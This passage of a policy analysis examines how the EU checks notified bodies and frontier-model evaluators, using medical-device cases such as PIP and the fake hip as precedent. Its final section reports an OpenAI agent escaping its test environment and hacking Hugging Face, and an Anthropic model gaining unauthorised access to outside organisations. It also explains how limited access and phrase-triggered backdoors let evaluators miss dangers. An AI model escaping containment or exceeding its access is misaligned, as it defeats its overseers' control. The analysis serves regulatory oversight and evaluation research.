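All notified bodies under the Act must take part, directly or through representatives, in a coordination group for which the European Commission is responsible. *Article 38* also requires the Commission to arrange for notifying authorities to exchange knowledge and good practice. The group could reveal differences in interpretation. Its members could also assess the same documentation separately and compare their conclusions, which would amount to a proficiency test. However, Article 38 requires only coordination and cooperation, and the group cannot discipline its members.

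### What accreditation adds

Accreditation adds a timetable for checks. ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, limits an accreditation cycle to five years. Within the cycle, the accreditation body must assess activities that represent the evaluator's whole scope, normally with on-site assessments at least every two years. It fully reassesses the evaluator before the cycle ends and may make an extra visit after a complaint.

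The timetable applies only to accredited bodies. For other bodies, the European Commission's text of *Article 29* refers to "regular monitoring" by the notifying authority but does not define "regular". Accreditation also has legal weight. Jacobs and colleagues explain that a body that conforms to the relevant harmonised standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. A notifying authority may then see little reason to repeat the accreditation body's work.

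ISO/IEC 17011 lets the accreditation body choose among several techniques, including file review, interviews, unannounced visits and witnessed assessment. For AI, witnessing probably suits the audit of quality management better than the rest of the procedure. An assessor can sit in while an auditor questions the provider's engineers about how they handle incidents. It is harder to observe someone reading technical documentation for three weeks, when an important mistake might be failing to ask for a further test. A review of the finished file would show more of that work.

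The Dutch accreditation council also had little real work to review when it accredited DEKRA and BSI, because neither had probably issued any Annex VII certificates by then. The council may have watched trial assessments or relied on similar work under other laws. The first surveillance visits after notification should therefore be more informative than the original accreditation.

Peer evaluators in turn assess accreditation bodies against ISO/IEC 17011, according to IAF. They read manuals and also accompany assessors on their visits. During such a visit, the provider's engineers explain their system to the notified body's auditor, while an assessor watches the auditor and a peer evaluator watches the assessor. If the system has a hidden fault, quite possibly none of them knows about it.

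Regulation 765/2008 requires national authorities to accept certificates from any accreditation body that has passed peer evaluation, so a notified body with a lenient accreditor could certify products for the whole EU market.

### How far proficiency testing reaches

The rules go further for testing laboratories, which ISO/IEC 17025 requires to monitor their performance by comparing their results with those of other laboratories, "where available and appropriate". UKAS (2026), the British national accreditation body, explains in a draft revision of its policy that laboratories can do this through proficiency testing, other comparisons between laboratories, or both.

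The international policy on the subject is P9, which ILAC (2024), then the worldwide association for laboratory accreditation, addressed to accreditation bodies. It covers proficiency testing and other comparisons. The Czech accreditation institute's version is marked as binding from January 2025.

Accredited laboratories often have to show that they get the right answer. An earlier edition of the UKAS policy required laboratories and inspection bodies to take part in suitable schemes, where these existed, before they could obtain accreditation or extend its scope. They had to perform satisfactorily or correct the cause of a poor result. The policy also listed other ways of checking results, such as analysing blind samples within the laboratory.

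A notified body accredited under ISO/IEC 17065, by contrast, has no general duty under that standard to compare its certification decisions with those of other certifiers. The standard does apply the laboratory standard to testing, but the effect depends on who runs the tests. A notified body might, for example, be assessing a system that spots banned visitors in a stadium's camera footage.

- If the notified body accepts the provider's own test results, it must be able to justify its confidence in them. It does not have to compare its own performance with anyone else's, because it has not tested anything.
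- If it tests the system itself, it must meet the applicable requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, although it needs no separate accreditation as a laboratory. The duty to compare results then applies, provided that a suitable comparison is available.
- If it subcontracts the tests, the outside laboratory has to meet the applicable requirements, and so the duty falls on the laboratory.

The first case may well be common, since Annex VII requires a notified body to run its own tests only when the provider's tests do not satisfy it. A body that is too easily satisfied will run fewer tests, so the one rule that could expose its errors will apply to it less often.

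Even in the other two cases, the comparison tests a measurement but not the decision to certify, which can be wrong even when the measurement is right. If three laboratories run the stadium system on the same images, and two find that it wrongly flags 0.4% of innocent visitors while the third finds 1.9%, something is probably wrong at the third. But the notified body also has to decide whether the images resemble a real crowd, whether 0.4% is acceptable when it means 240 false alarms in a stadium of 60,000 people, and whether the provider's plan for human review would cope with those alarms.

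ISO/IEC 17065 safeguards these judgements by requiring that people who took no part in the evaluation review the results and make the certification decision. A reviewer can catch weak reasoning, but works from the same file as the evaluators and may not notice a test that nobody thought to run.

The limit partly reflects how accreditation developed. APAC (2026), the association of accreditation bodies in the Asia-Pacific region, defines proficiency testing activities as comparisons of tests, calibrations and inspections, and does not mention certification decisions. Until the end of 2025, accreditation also had two worldwide organisations, ILAC and IAF. According to their successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation, ILAC's recognition arrangement covered testing, calibration and inspection, while IAF's covered the certification of products and management systems. P9 came from ILAC, the laboratory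 side. The merged organisation could now write a policy for certifiers too, but the merger does not in itself extend P9 to them.

It is reasonable to treat certifiers differently, because two competent certifiers might disagree about an acceptable risk without either being wrong, whereas a reference laboratory can establish the lead concentration in a blood sample. But inspection bodies also rely on professional judgement, and UKAS included them in its policy. Some parts of a certifier's work also have right answers, such as checking whether the provider tested the system on its own training data.

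For AI, much depends on whether a scheme is "available and appropriate". A body looking for one could start with EPTIS, an international database of proficiency tests to which the earlier UKAS policy refers readers. The AI Act's rules on notified bodies do not name a scheme or require anyone to create one. Most of the harmonised standards were still missing in October 2026, so an organiser would have to choose its own methods and pass marks.

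Comparison is much easier for some of the three biometric categories than for others. For identification, an organiser can use images of people whose identities it knows and count the errors. Emotion recognition is harder because the organiser would need to know what the people in the recordings felt. Actors can perform anger, but a system that recognises performed anger may fail with real customers. A proficiency scheme might therefore be useful for one part of a notified body's scope and of little use for another.

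### Management-system auditors and the planned guidelines

Some AI certificates cover only a company's management system. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against it. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system auditors, adding requirements on what auditors must know about AI and how long audits should take. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already requires certification bodies to monitor their auditors, including by observing them at work.

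These rules on competence and conduct should help clients avoid an auditor who knows nothing about machine learning or who spends far too little time auditing a large developer. They do not measure how often auditors miss faults. Like ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard does not by itself qualify a body for Annex VII.

The European Commission's planned guidelines on competence and designation could give more detail on what it expects of notified bodies. Their announced subject is entry to the system, so they might not cover later monitoring. The 2026 amendments set deadlines for some other guidance, including 2 September 2027 for guidance on how providers monitor their systems after sale, but the amended articles on notified bodies set no deadline for these guidelines. Readers can look for a final version on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a website that collects guidance on the Act.

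Much will depend on what the guidelines accept as evidence of competence. Requiring diplomas and years of experience would only repeat what Article 31 already implies. The guidelines could introduce a test of results, without changing the Act, if they required applicants to show how they performed on cases with known answers. When Jacobs and colleagues judged the existing standards well suited to AI, they meant that the standards cover the right kinds of competence, not that competent bodies seldom miss a fault.

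### Could an authority test a notified body anyway?

The Act seems to allow tests of notified bodies' judgement. A notifying authority could write the technical documentation for an invented system and plant ten defects in it, such as a group of users missing from the training data or an accuracy figure that the test records do not support. It could send the file to every body it monitors and count the defects each one finds. Since the authorities must develop their monitoring procedures together, they could agree to do this across the EU. A very poor score would give an authority a strong reason to investigate under Article 36, and the Commission could treat it as a reason to doubt the body's competence under Article 37.

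One round would not give a precise score. If a body found eight of the ten defects, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate would run from about 44% to 97%. Finding only one or two would be enough to show that a body is weak, but ranking the good ones would take repeated rounds. The exercise would also test only how well a body reads documents. To check whether it can find a fault by testing, the authority would need a working system with a known fault. That would cost more, and notifying authorities may not have the staff to build one.

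The legal powers and sanctions are largely in place. The Act requires monitoring, up-to-date documents and an investigation when there is sufficient reason, and accredited bodies also receive regular visits. Bodies must compare their results with others' only for testing, and only where a suitable comparison exists. The Act does not require a notified body to show, before or after designation, that it can find a fault the examiner already knows about.

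## What happened when Europe's medical-device notified bodies were tested?

The AI Act borrowed its system of notified bodies from older product laws, and medical devices offer the longest record of how such bodies perform. From the 1990s until 2021, the main device law was Directive 93/42. The manufacturer of an implant chose and paid a notified body, which audited its quality system and, for the riskiest devices, also examined the design. If the body was satisfied, the manufacturer could put the CE mark on the product and sell it anywhere in the EU. A fraud at a French manufacturer showed how much a notified body could overlook, and journalists later tested other notified bodies with invented implants.

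### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone to save money. More than 400,000 women worldwide received them, according to *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices*. In France alone, surgeons removed the implants from over 18,600 women, according to *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

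PIP's notified body was the German company TÜV Rheinland. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing every visit in advance, and never inspected its business records or had the implants inspected. Its job was to assess the quality system, and a quality manual doesn't show which materials a factory buys. The French authority discovered the silicone in 2010.

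Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second held that a notified body's work did not serve to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough as long as nothing looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the directive required (case C-219/15, *Schmitt*).

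The European Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations under the directive. One of these was to suspend or withdraw a certificate when a manufacturer no longer complied, and that obligation would mean nothing if the body could ignore warning signs. The court also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that the purpose of the procedure was to protect the people who use the devices. It left the question of when patients could claim damages to national law.

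A notified body must investigate only when it has evidence that a device may not comply, but it may never find such evidence if it looks only at what the manufacturer shows it. The AI Act has the same weakness because it makes visits and further tests after certification optional. Like the device directive, the Act requires a notified body to suspend or withdraw the certificate of a system that no longer complies, unless the provider corrects the problem. A court could therefore apply the reasoning in *Schmitt* to AI, although the judgment interprets a different law.

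An AI provider could commit a similar fraud by documenting a face-recognition model trained on people of all ages but shipping a cheaper one trained mostly on students. An announced audit of its procedures might find nothing wrong. To catch the switch, the notified body would have to compare the version customers run with the one it assessed.

### The hip implant of 2012

The medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant called the Changi TMH, modelled on an all-metal hip that was recalled in 2010. Reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and took the implant to notified bodies. The dossier stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012), so an assessor could have found the fault by reading it.

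The reporters asked 14 of the 78 notified bodies for quotations, which ranged from €2,750 to €50,000. Some bodies competed on speed and on their clients' success rates, and one in Hungary said that clients rarely, if ever, failed. Only four of the 14 raised concerns about the implant, according to a second-hand account by Mesh Medical Device News Desk.

The quotations were not approvals. Godlee (2012), who edited the BMJ, writes in *Undercover action* that the reporters eventually submitted the dossier to one body. It was happy with the design and said it would approve the device, subject to manufacturing documents and a factory visit. ICIJ identifies this body as EVPU in Slovakia. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions a second provisional approval, in the Czech Republic, but Godlee describes only one submission.

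Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports the bodies' replies. EVPU declined to comment. The Czech body ITC, where an official had told reporters that it was on the manufacturer's side and not the patients', insisted that it had complied with the law. SGS, whose Budapest office was among the 14, said its technical review would have caught the problem and the hip would not have received a CE mark. That may be true, but it was not tested, because by Godlee's account SGS never had the dossier to review.

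Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, responded in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015). The association's members had agreed to make a voluntary code of conduct compulsory for all of them. The code covers organisation, competence and assessment practices. Team-NB also said its members would accept strong, harmonised surveillance by member states and the Commission.

### The mandarin net of 2014

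Two years later the Dutch consumer programme Radar made a fake pelvic mesh, an implant that surgeons use to treat prolapse, from a net bag that had held mandarins. The reporters wrote a brochure and a technical file based on four real manufacturers' meshes, according to *Dutch TV exposes farce of pelvic* (2014), and went to notified bodies with a hidden camera. In ICIJ's *How reporting on the medical device industry has changed* (2023), the reporter Jet Schouten recalls being told that there was no problem with selling the mesh.

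Accounts differ on how many bodies were willing to approve the mesh. TÜV Austria's *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar', 1-12 & 8-12-2014* (2014) lists four organisations that Radar visited: BSI, Eurofins, Kiwa Meyer and TÜV Austria itself. But BSI replied in Radar's *Reactie* that the footage came from one of BSI's training courses and was heavily edited. If so, at most three of the four gave an opinion on the file. The trade news site PMLive reports that Schouten convinced one.

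TÜV Austria denies that it was convinced. It had done only a preliminary review and had given the reporters a list of 14 objections, which is visible on screen for about twenty seconds. The clinical evaluation did not meet the formal requirements for a review by medical experts. The risk management file and the document showing that the mesh met the essential requirements, which include sterility and compatibility with the body, were missing. TÜV Austria had asked for a sample several times without getting one. It had quoted at least 80 hours of work for the full procedure, which the reporters never ordered.

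On this evidence, TÜV Austria did not approve a fruit net, but its reply is not wholly reassuring. Its expert described the objections as mostly formal, and had told the reporters that only one in 250 sets of product documentation failed. TÜV Austria explains that manufacturers correct their faults during the process, and that only one manufacturer had given up. A very low failure rate could mean that a body insists on every correction or that it asks for too few.

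On 2 December, the day after the broadcast, the Dutch health minister Edith Schippers told parliament that the test had clearly shown the system failing, as recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*. She said this was no surprise, because notified bodies varied in quality and expertise. TÜV Austria published its objections eight days later.

### What so few cases can show

The hip investigation shows that at least one notified body could read a file disclosing a dangerous fault and still accept the design, but a single case can't establish an error rate for notified bodies. With one miss in one test, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 3% to 100%. The 14 sales conversations are a larger sample, but reporters chose whom to visit and what to publish, and salespeople who raised no concerns had not carried out an examination.

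Neither investigation completed the procedure. EVPU still had to see manufacturing documents and visit the factory. The hip might have failed at that stage because the factory did not exist, although a visit would not have made the design safer. The reporters also submitted no sound implant for comparison, so a body that objected to everything would have done well in their test.

The investigations and the PIP case tested different skills. EVPU misjudged a fault that was shown in the hip implant's paperwork, so better reading would have helped. TÜV Rheinland was assessing PIP, whose product did not match its paperwork, and stopping PIP required someone to look at the product or the invoices.

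A 2016 BMJ study of 206 devices approved in both Europe and the United States, described by ICIJ, found that those approved first in Europe had nearly three times the rate of safety alerts and recalls of those approved first in the United States. Earlier work by Boston Consulting Group, paid for by industry groups, found almost identical recall rates in the two systems. Even if the BMJ figure is right, it doesn't measure the notified bodies' mistakes. European law demanded less clinical evidence than American law, so a body could follow the rules and still certify a device that later failed.

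### How the EU tightened its oversight

Reform began before the mesh broadcast. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other countries joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies, an arrangement known as joint assessment. In September of that year, the Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every three years. The recommendation was not legally binding. After *Schmitt*, Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported uncertainty about whether such visits were needed.

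*The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* reports that the number of notified bodies fell from 75 to 58 over several years and attributes the drop to the scrutiny that followed the fake hip. The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests* reports a fall from 81 to 56 and credits cross-auditing, Commission oversight and higher standards. Schippers said that ten bodies had been taken off the market by December 2014. The two reports imply that between 23% and 31% of the bodies disappeared, but some may have merged or left for commercial reasons, so this is not the share that failed an inspection.

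In its reply to Radar, BSI said that a few other notified bodies applied the requirements unevenly. It had learned this from the files of manufacturers that had switched to BSI, and it had pressed the British regulator to act.

The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, made oversight much more specific. Under Article 39, a joint assessment team, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other member states, examines each applicant for notified-body status together with the national authority. Article 44 requires the authority to reassess and visit every notified body at least once a year, and to watch its staff audit a manufacturer. Article 45 requires the authority to sample finished assessments, especially those of high-risk devices, and check whether the evidence supports the notified body's conclusions.

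The table compares these controls with the AI Act's, including the monitoring duties described in the previous section.

| Control | Medical Device Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before designation | National authority and joint team, with a visit | National authority; other countries and the Commission can object after notification |
| Routine checks | Every year, on site | Monitoring, with no set frequency or method |
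| Witnessed assessment | Required | Not required, though an accreditation body may do it |
| Review of finished files | Required, using a sampling plan | Possible, but not required |
| Complete reassessment | Every five years, with a joint team | None; designation has no fixed term |
| Unannounced audits of manufacturers | At least every five years, usually with tests on a sample of devices | Periodic audits; surprise visits not required |
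| Second opinion on the product | Expert panels for certain high-risk devices | None required |

File sampling could have exposed the hip's flaws, since a competent reviewer who opened the dossier would have read about the metal ions. It could not have exposed PIP's fraud if the paperwork was in order, but a surprise visit that included testing the implants might have. The device law now has a control for each kind of failure, whereas the AI Act leaves both controls to the discretion of authorities and notified bodies.

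If a notified body has issued 200 certificates and ten are unjustified, an authority that picks ten files at random has only a 41% chance of picking at least one of the unjustified ones. The reviewer must then recognise the error. Sampling high-risk devices more heavily makes the authority more likely to pick up mistakes on the devices where they do most damage. But the regulation doesn't require authorities to test notified bodies by submitting a file with a known fault, as the journalists did, so even these controls don't measure how often notified bodies miss faults.

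In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device regulation to reduce costs and delays. It would, among other changes, end the five-year limit on certificates and move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where machinery now is. The European Parliament and Council must agree to the proposal, and the controls in the table apply until they adopt changes to them. The revision could also lengthen the intervals between checks on notified bodies, so Articles 39, 44 and 45 of any final text are worth comparing with the current versions.

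### Shortages, delay and the comparison with AI

By February 2020, three months before the stricter rules were due to apply, only 11 notified bodies had authorisation under them, according to *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*. The EU postponed the start to May 2021, which *Medical device regulation (MDR) in health technology enterprises* attributes to the pandemic and to the wish to relieve pressure on authorities, companies and notified bodies. The EU later extended the deadline for older devices too, as *The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation* notes.

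Several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much stricter checks on notified bodies contributed to shortages. All the bodies needed new designations, manufacturers had to supply more clinical evidence, and devices already on the market needed new certificates. A member of the Dutch House of Representatives blamed the capacity problem on this last requirement. Joint assessments probably also slowed designation. Yearly visits and file reviews come after designation, so they cannot explain why so few bodies were ready in 2020. They do, however, take up the time of people who could be assessing products.

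Industry groups had warned about delay for years. In 2013 they campaigned against a central EU agency for high-risk devices, claiming it would delay treatments by three years. They used the example of an imaginary patient, Florence, who needed a new catheter treatment for high blood pressure. A trial with 535 patients later found that the treatment lowered blood pressure no better than a sham procedure, according to ICIJ. Medtronic, the manufacturer, blamed the trial's design. The campaign had assumed that the treatment worked, in which case delaying it would have harmed patients.

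The commercial relationship between manufacturers and notified bodies is the part of the record that applies most directly to AI. Providers of biometric AI will also choose and pay their notified bodies, including some of the same companies, such as BSI. The AI Act forbids applying to two bodies at once, but the old device rules did too, and reporters still collected price quotations from 14 bodies before submitting a file. An AI provider could also approach several bodies before applying, to find the most lenient one.

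Other parts of the medical-device experience apply less well to AI. A patient whose implant ruptures will return to a surgeon, who can report it, but someone wrongly rejected by a face-recognition system may never learn that the software was at fault. AI authorities can therefore rely less on accident reports to identify weak notified bodies. But software is easier to re-examine, because an authority with access to a copy of the certified version could run new tests on it without destroying a product or operating on anyone.

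The lighter AI rules will matter most for biometrics, because a body that assesses only biometric systems is not covered by a second set of rules. A body that assesses AI in medical devices is also designated under the device law, which requires yearly visits. The national authority could still choose to apply the same checks to biometric bodies. These would come after designation, so they need not delay the first certificates, but the authority would need people who can judge a biometric assessment, and notified bodies will be trying to hire the same people.

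## Who may evaluate general-purpose AI models under EU rules?

Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models, which have their own rules in the AI Act. The strictest rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, which could do serious harm across the EU. Evaluators of these models don't need accreditation. Developers choose their own outside evaluators, and the European Commission can also run its own evaluations or appoint experts to do them.

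### The duty to evaluate

Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The article does not require an outsider to do any of this.

That expectation comes from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

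The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 but can do so in another way, possibly without an outside evaluator.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that signing the Code gives developers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a developer that follows the Code also complies with the Act. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

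### When a signatory needs outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must have qualified outside evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions.

The first covers a model that is at least as safe as an earlier "safe reference model". A developer might use it for a smaller, cheaper version of a chatbot model it already sells. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no reason to expect it to pose a materially greater risk. The earlier model may never have had an outside evaluation, because models already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as references.

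This exception shouldn't cover a new flagship model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors. But developers may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. A model that passes the comparison and completes the rest of the risk assessment can apparently become the reference for the next one. Several small gains might therefore add up to a large one without an outside evaluator examining the model.

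The second exception applies when a developer has searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. A developer using this exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, but it can still release the model.

While the Code was in draft, the think tank interface had proposed a very similar rule that would require outside assessment by default and allow an exemption only after an unsuccessful four-week search for an assessor. It also wanted the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for assessors, which the Code does not include.

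### Who counts as adequately qualified

An outside evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, and skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. Only the requirements for expertise, skill and experience concern its ability to find faults.

Samwald and colleagues list indicative qualifications for evaluation teams in general: a PhD or equivalent research experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, or three years' work in a relevant field. A firm of three virologists who had run a few earlier evaluations would probably qualify to test whether a model helps people make a pathogen, but these qualifications don't measure how often the firm would fail to detect a model that does.

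The evaluator must also be independent. The Code defines this as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching its conclusions free of the developer's control. The Code does not explain when ordinary fees become financial dependence, so it is unclear whether an evaluator that earns half its income from one developer counts as independent.

The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria. It must explain its choice in the Model Report, a document on the model's risks that the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report it submits first need not explain the choice of evaluator, so the AI Office may not learn who tested a model until three weeks after the public starts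 using it. The AI Office can question the choice then, but the Code gives it no power to approve evaluators in advance.

The AI Office does get some material for judging the evaluations themselves. The Model Report must include any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. A skilled reader could use these for the kind of file review that the medical-device law requires, but the Code does not oblige the AI Office to do one.

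The first evaluator's mistakes may also be discovered after the model's release. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. If one of them finds a danger that the first evaluator missed, nobody has to record the miss or consider it when hiring the first evaluator again.

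### Why a good evaluator can fail with thin access

An evaluator's results depend on how much access the developer gives it, as well as on its skill. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent in one of every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who can make only 300 attempts has a 74% chance of never seeing those instructions. With 3,000 attempts, the chance falls to 5%.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways limited access can lead evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities. Query limits can make a result statistically meaningless. Safety filters can block answers that the underlying model is able to give, and someone may later remove the filters. An evaluator who cannot read the model's reasoning may struggle to tell whether the model is refusing to answer or doesn't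 know the answer.

Some faults in a model may be almost impossible to find from outside. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when it sees a particular phrase. An evaluator who can only ask the model questions has to guess the phrase, but one with access to its internals can look for unusual patterns in how the output responds to changes in the input.

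The Code requires "adequate" access, including access to internals "as appropriate". Charnock and colleagues note that the Code's definition of "appropriate" covers three standards, and they propose a level of access for each.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Matching standard in the Code | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning; minimal information | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
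| AL2 | A partial view of the internals; substantial information | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model; comprehensive information | More innovative methods | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The match between levels and standards is the researchers' interpretation, which the Code doesn't adopt. The Code's lowest standard, best practice, is also partly circular, because the Code defines it as the methods that developers of these models accept as best. If they all limit evaluators to asking a model questions and seeing its answers, that can become best practice. However, a recital recognises that appropriate measures will often have to reach at least the state of the art.

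Evaluators also need enough time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rushed evaluators tend to reuse existing tests instead of designing new ones for the model, and they can't rerun tests that fail for technical reasons.

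Developers have good reasons to limit access. An evaluator with a version of the model that never refuses requests could misuse it or leak what it learns about the safeguards. Even the probabilities that a model assigns to its next words can reveal details of its design. Evaluators that work for several companies may pass secrets from one to another, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can let evaluators run deeper tests through a controlled interface without handing over the model itself, and can adopt confidentiality rules and on-site reading rooms from other industries.

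The researchers also argue that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside evaluations. This is their weakest argument, because companies have mostly volunteered to give only limited access, which is little evidence that they would gain from granting more. The technical reply is stronger, though the researchers concede that some of the privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome to use at scale.

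Access also complicates any test of the evaluators. If an evaluator misses a known fault at AL1, the organiser cannot tell whether the evaluator lacked skill or access. The organiser would have to give every participant the same level of access, preferably the level they get in real work, and report that level with the scores.

### Experts who work for the Commission

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It can check whether the developer complies with the Act if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on these models. The Commission may carry out the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, from the panel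 or elsewhere.

The experts must meet the Article 68(2) criteria for panel membership: expertise in AI, independence from AI developers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The Act doesn't describe how to measure their accuracy.

In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added detailed rules. The European Commission can select experts through an open call with published criteria and keep a standing list of them for later evaluations. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire outside testers through public procurement.

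To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. A company that tested a model for OpenAI in March might therefore have trouble being appointed to evaluate a Google model in September. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably wise, because much of the experience in testing frontier models comes from working for their developers.

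The Commission can get far better access than most private evaluators. It can demand the source code, the model's parameters and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are testing. An expert with these powers could work at AL3 or beyond.

The regulation lets the Commission end an expert's appointment on three grounds: serious doubt about the expert's independence, failure to protect confidential information, or proof from the developer that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. Since accuracy is one of the criteria, a developer could in principle have an incompetent expert removed. However, developers have an incentive to complain about experts who raise false alarms but not about those who miss real dangers. A procurement contract could add performance conditions, but the regulation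 doesn't require them.

Under Article 75a(7), which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, the AI Office may also appoint independent external experts and auditors to help it monitor the AI systems under its exclusive supervision, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. It can also borrow experts from national authorities that agree. The article sets no qualifications for the auditors, and the selection rules for Article 92 experts don't apply to them. This power doesn't cover models themselves, so the AI Office would have to use Article 92 to evaluate the model behind the chatbot. If a system under its supervision needs a conformity assessment, a notified body does it.

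### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can now fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Days before the powers took effect, the responsible unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

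Based on the Code's figures, if three people spent 20 business days on each of the four named risks, evaluating a single model would take 240 person-days, or more than a year of one person's time. The unit also has other work, so the Commission will probably need outside experts if it wants to evaluate more than a few models a year. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office is to receive adequate resources, but the amount is left to the normal budget procedure.

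According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman pointed out that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict or recall them.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerned two incidents from the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model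 had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office wrote to both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

External evaluation was thus among the first subjects the AI Office asked about, and the answers could show how developers choose their evaluators and how much access they give them. But these reports describe only requests for information, and none mentions a completed evaluation under Article 92. The AI Office normally requests information first, because it can evaluate a model for compliance only when that information is insufficient.

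In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office sought expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the scientific panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Formal designation or flexibility

The EU applies its most formal checks to the evaluators of high-risk AI systems, but few of those systems are frontier models. The table compares these evaluators, called notified bodies, with the two groups that evaluate frontier models.

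| | Notified bodies | Evaluators hired under the Code | Experts appointed under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they evaluate | High-risk AI systems | Models with systemic risk | General-purpose models |
| Who judges their competence | A national authority | The developer | The Commission |
| Accreditation | Optional, but speeds up designation | Not required | Not required |
| Access to the model's parameters | Last resort | Where appropriate | Whenever the evaluation needs it |
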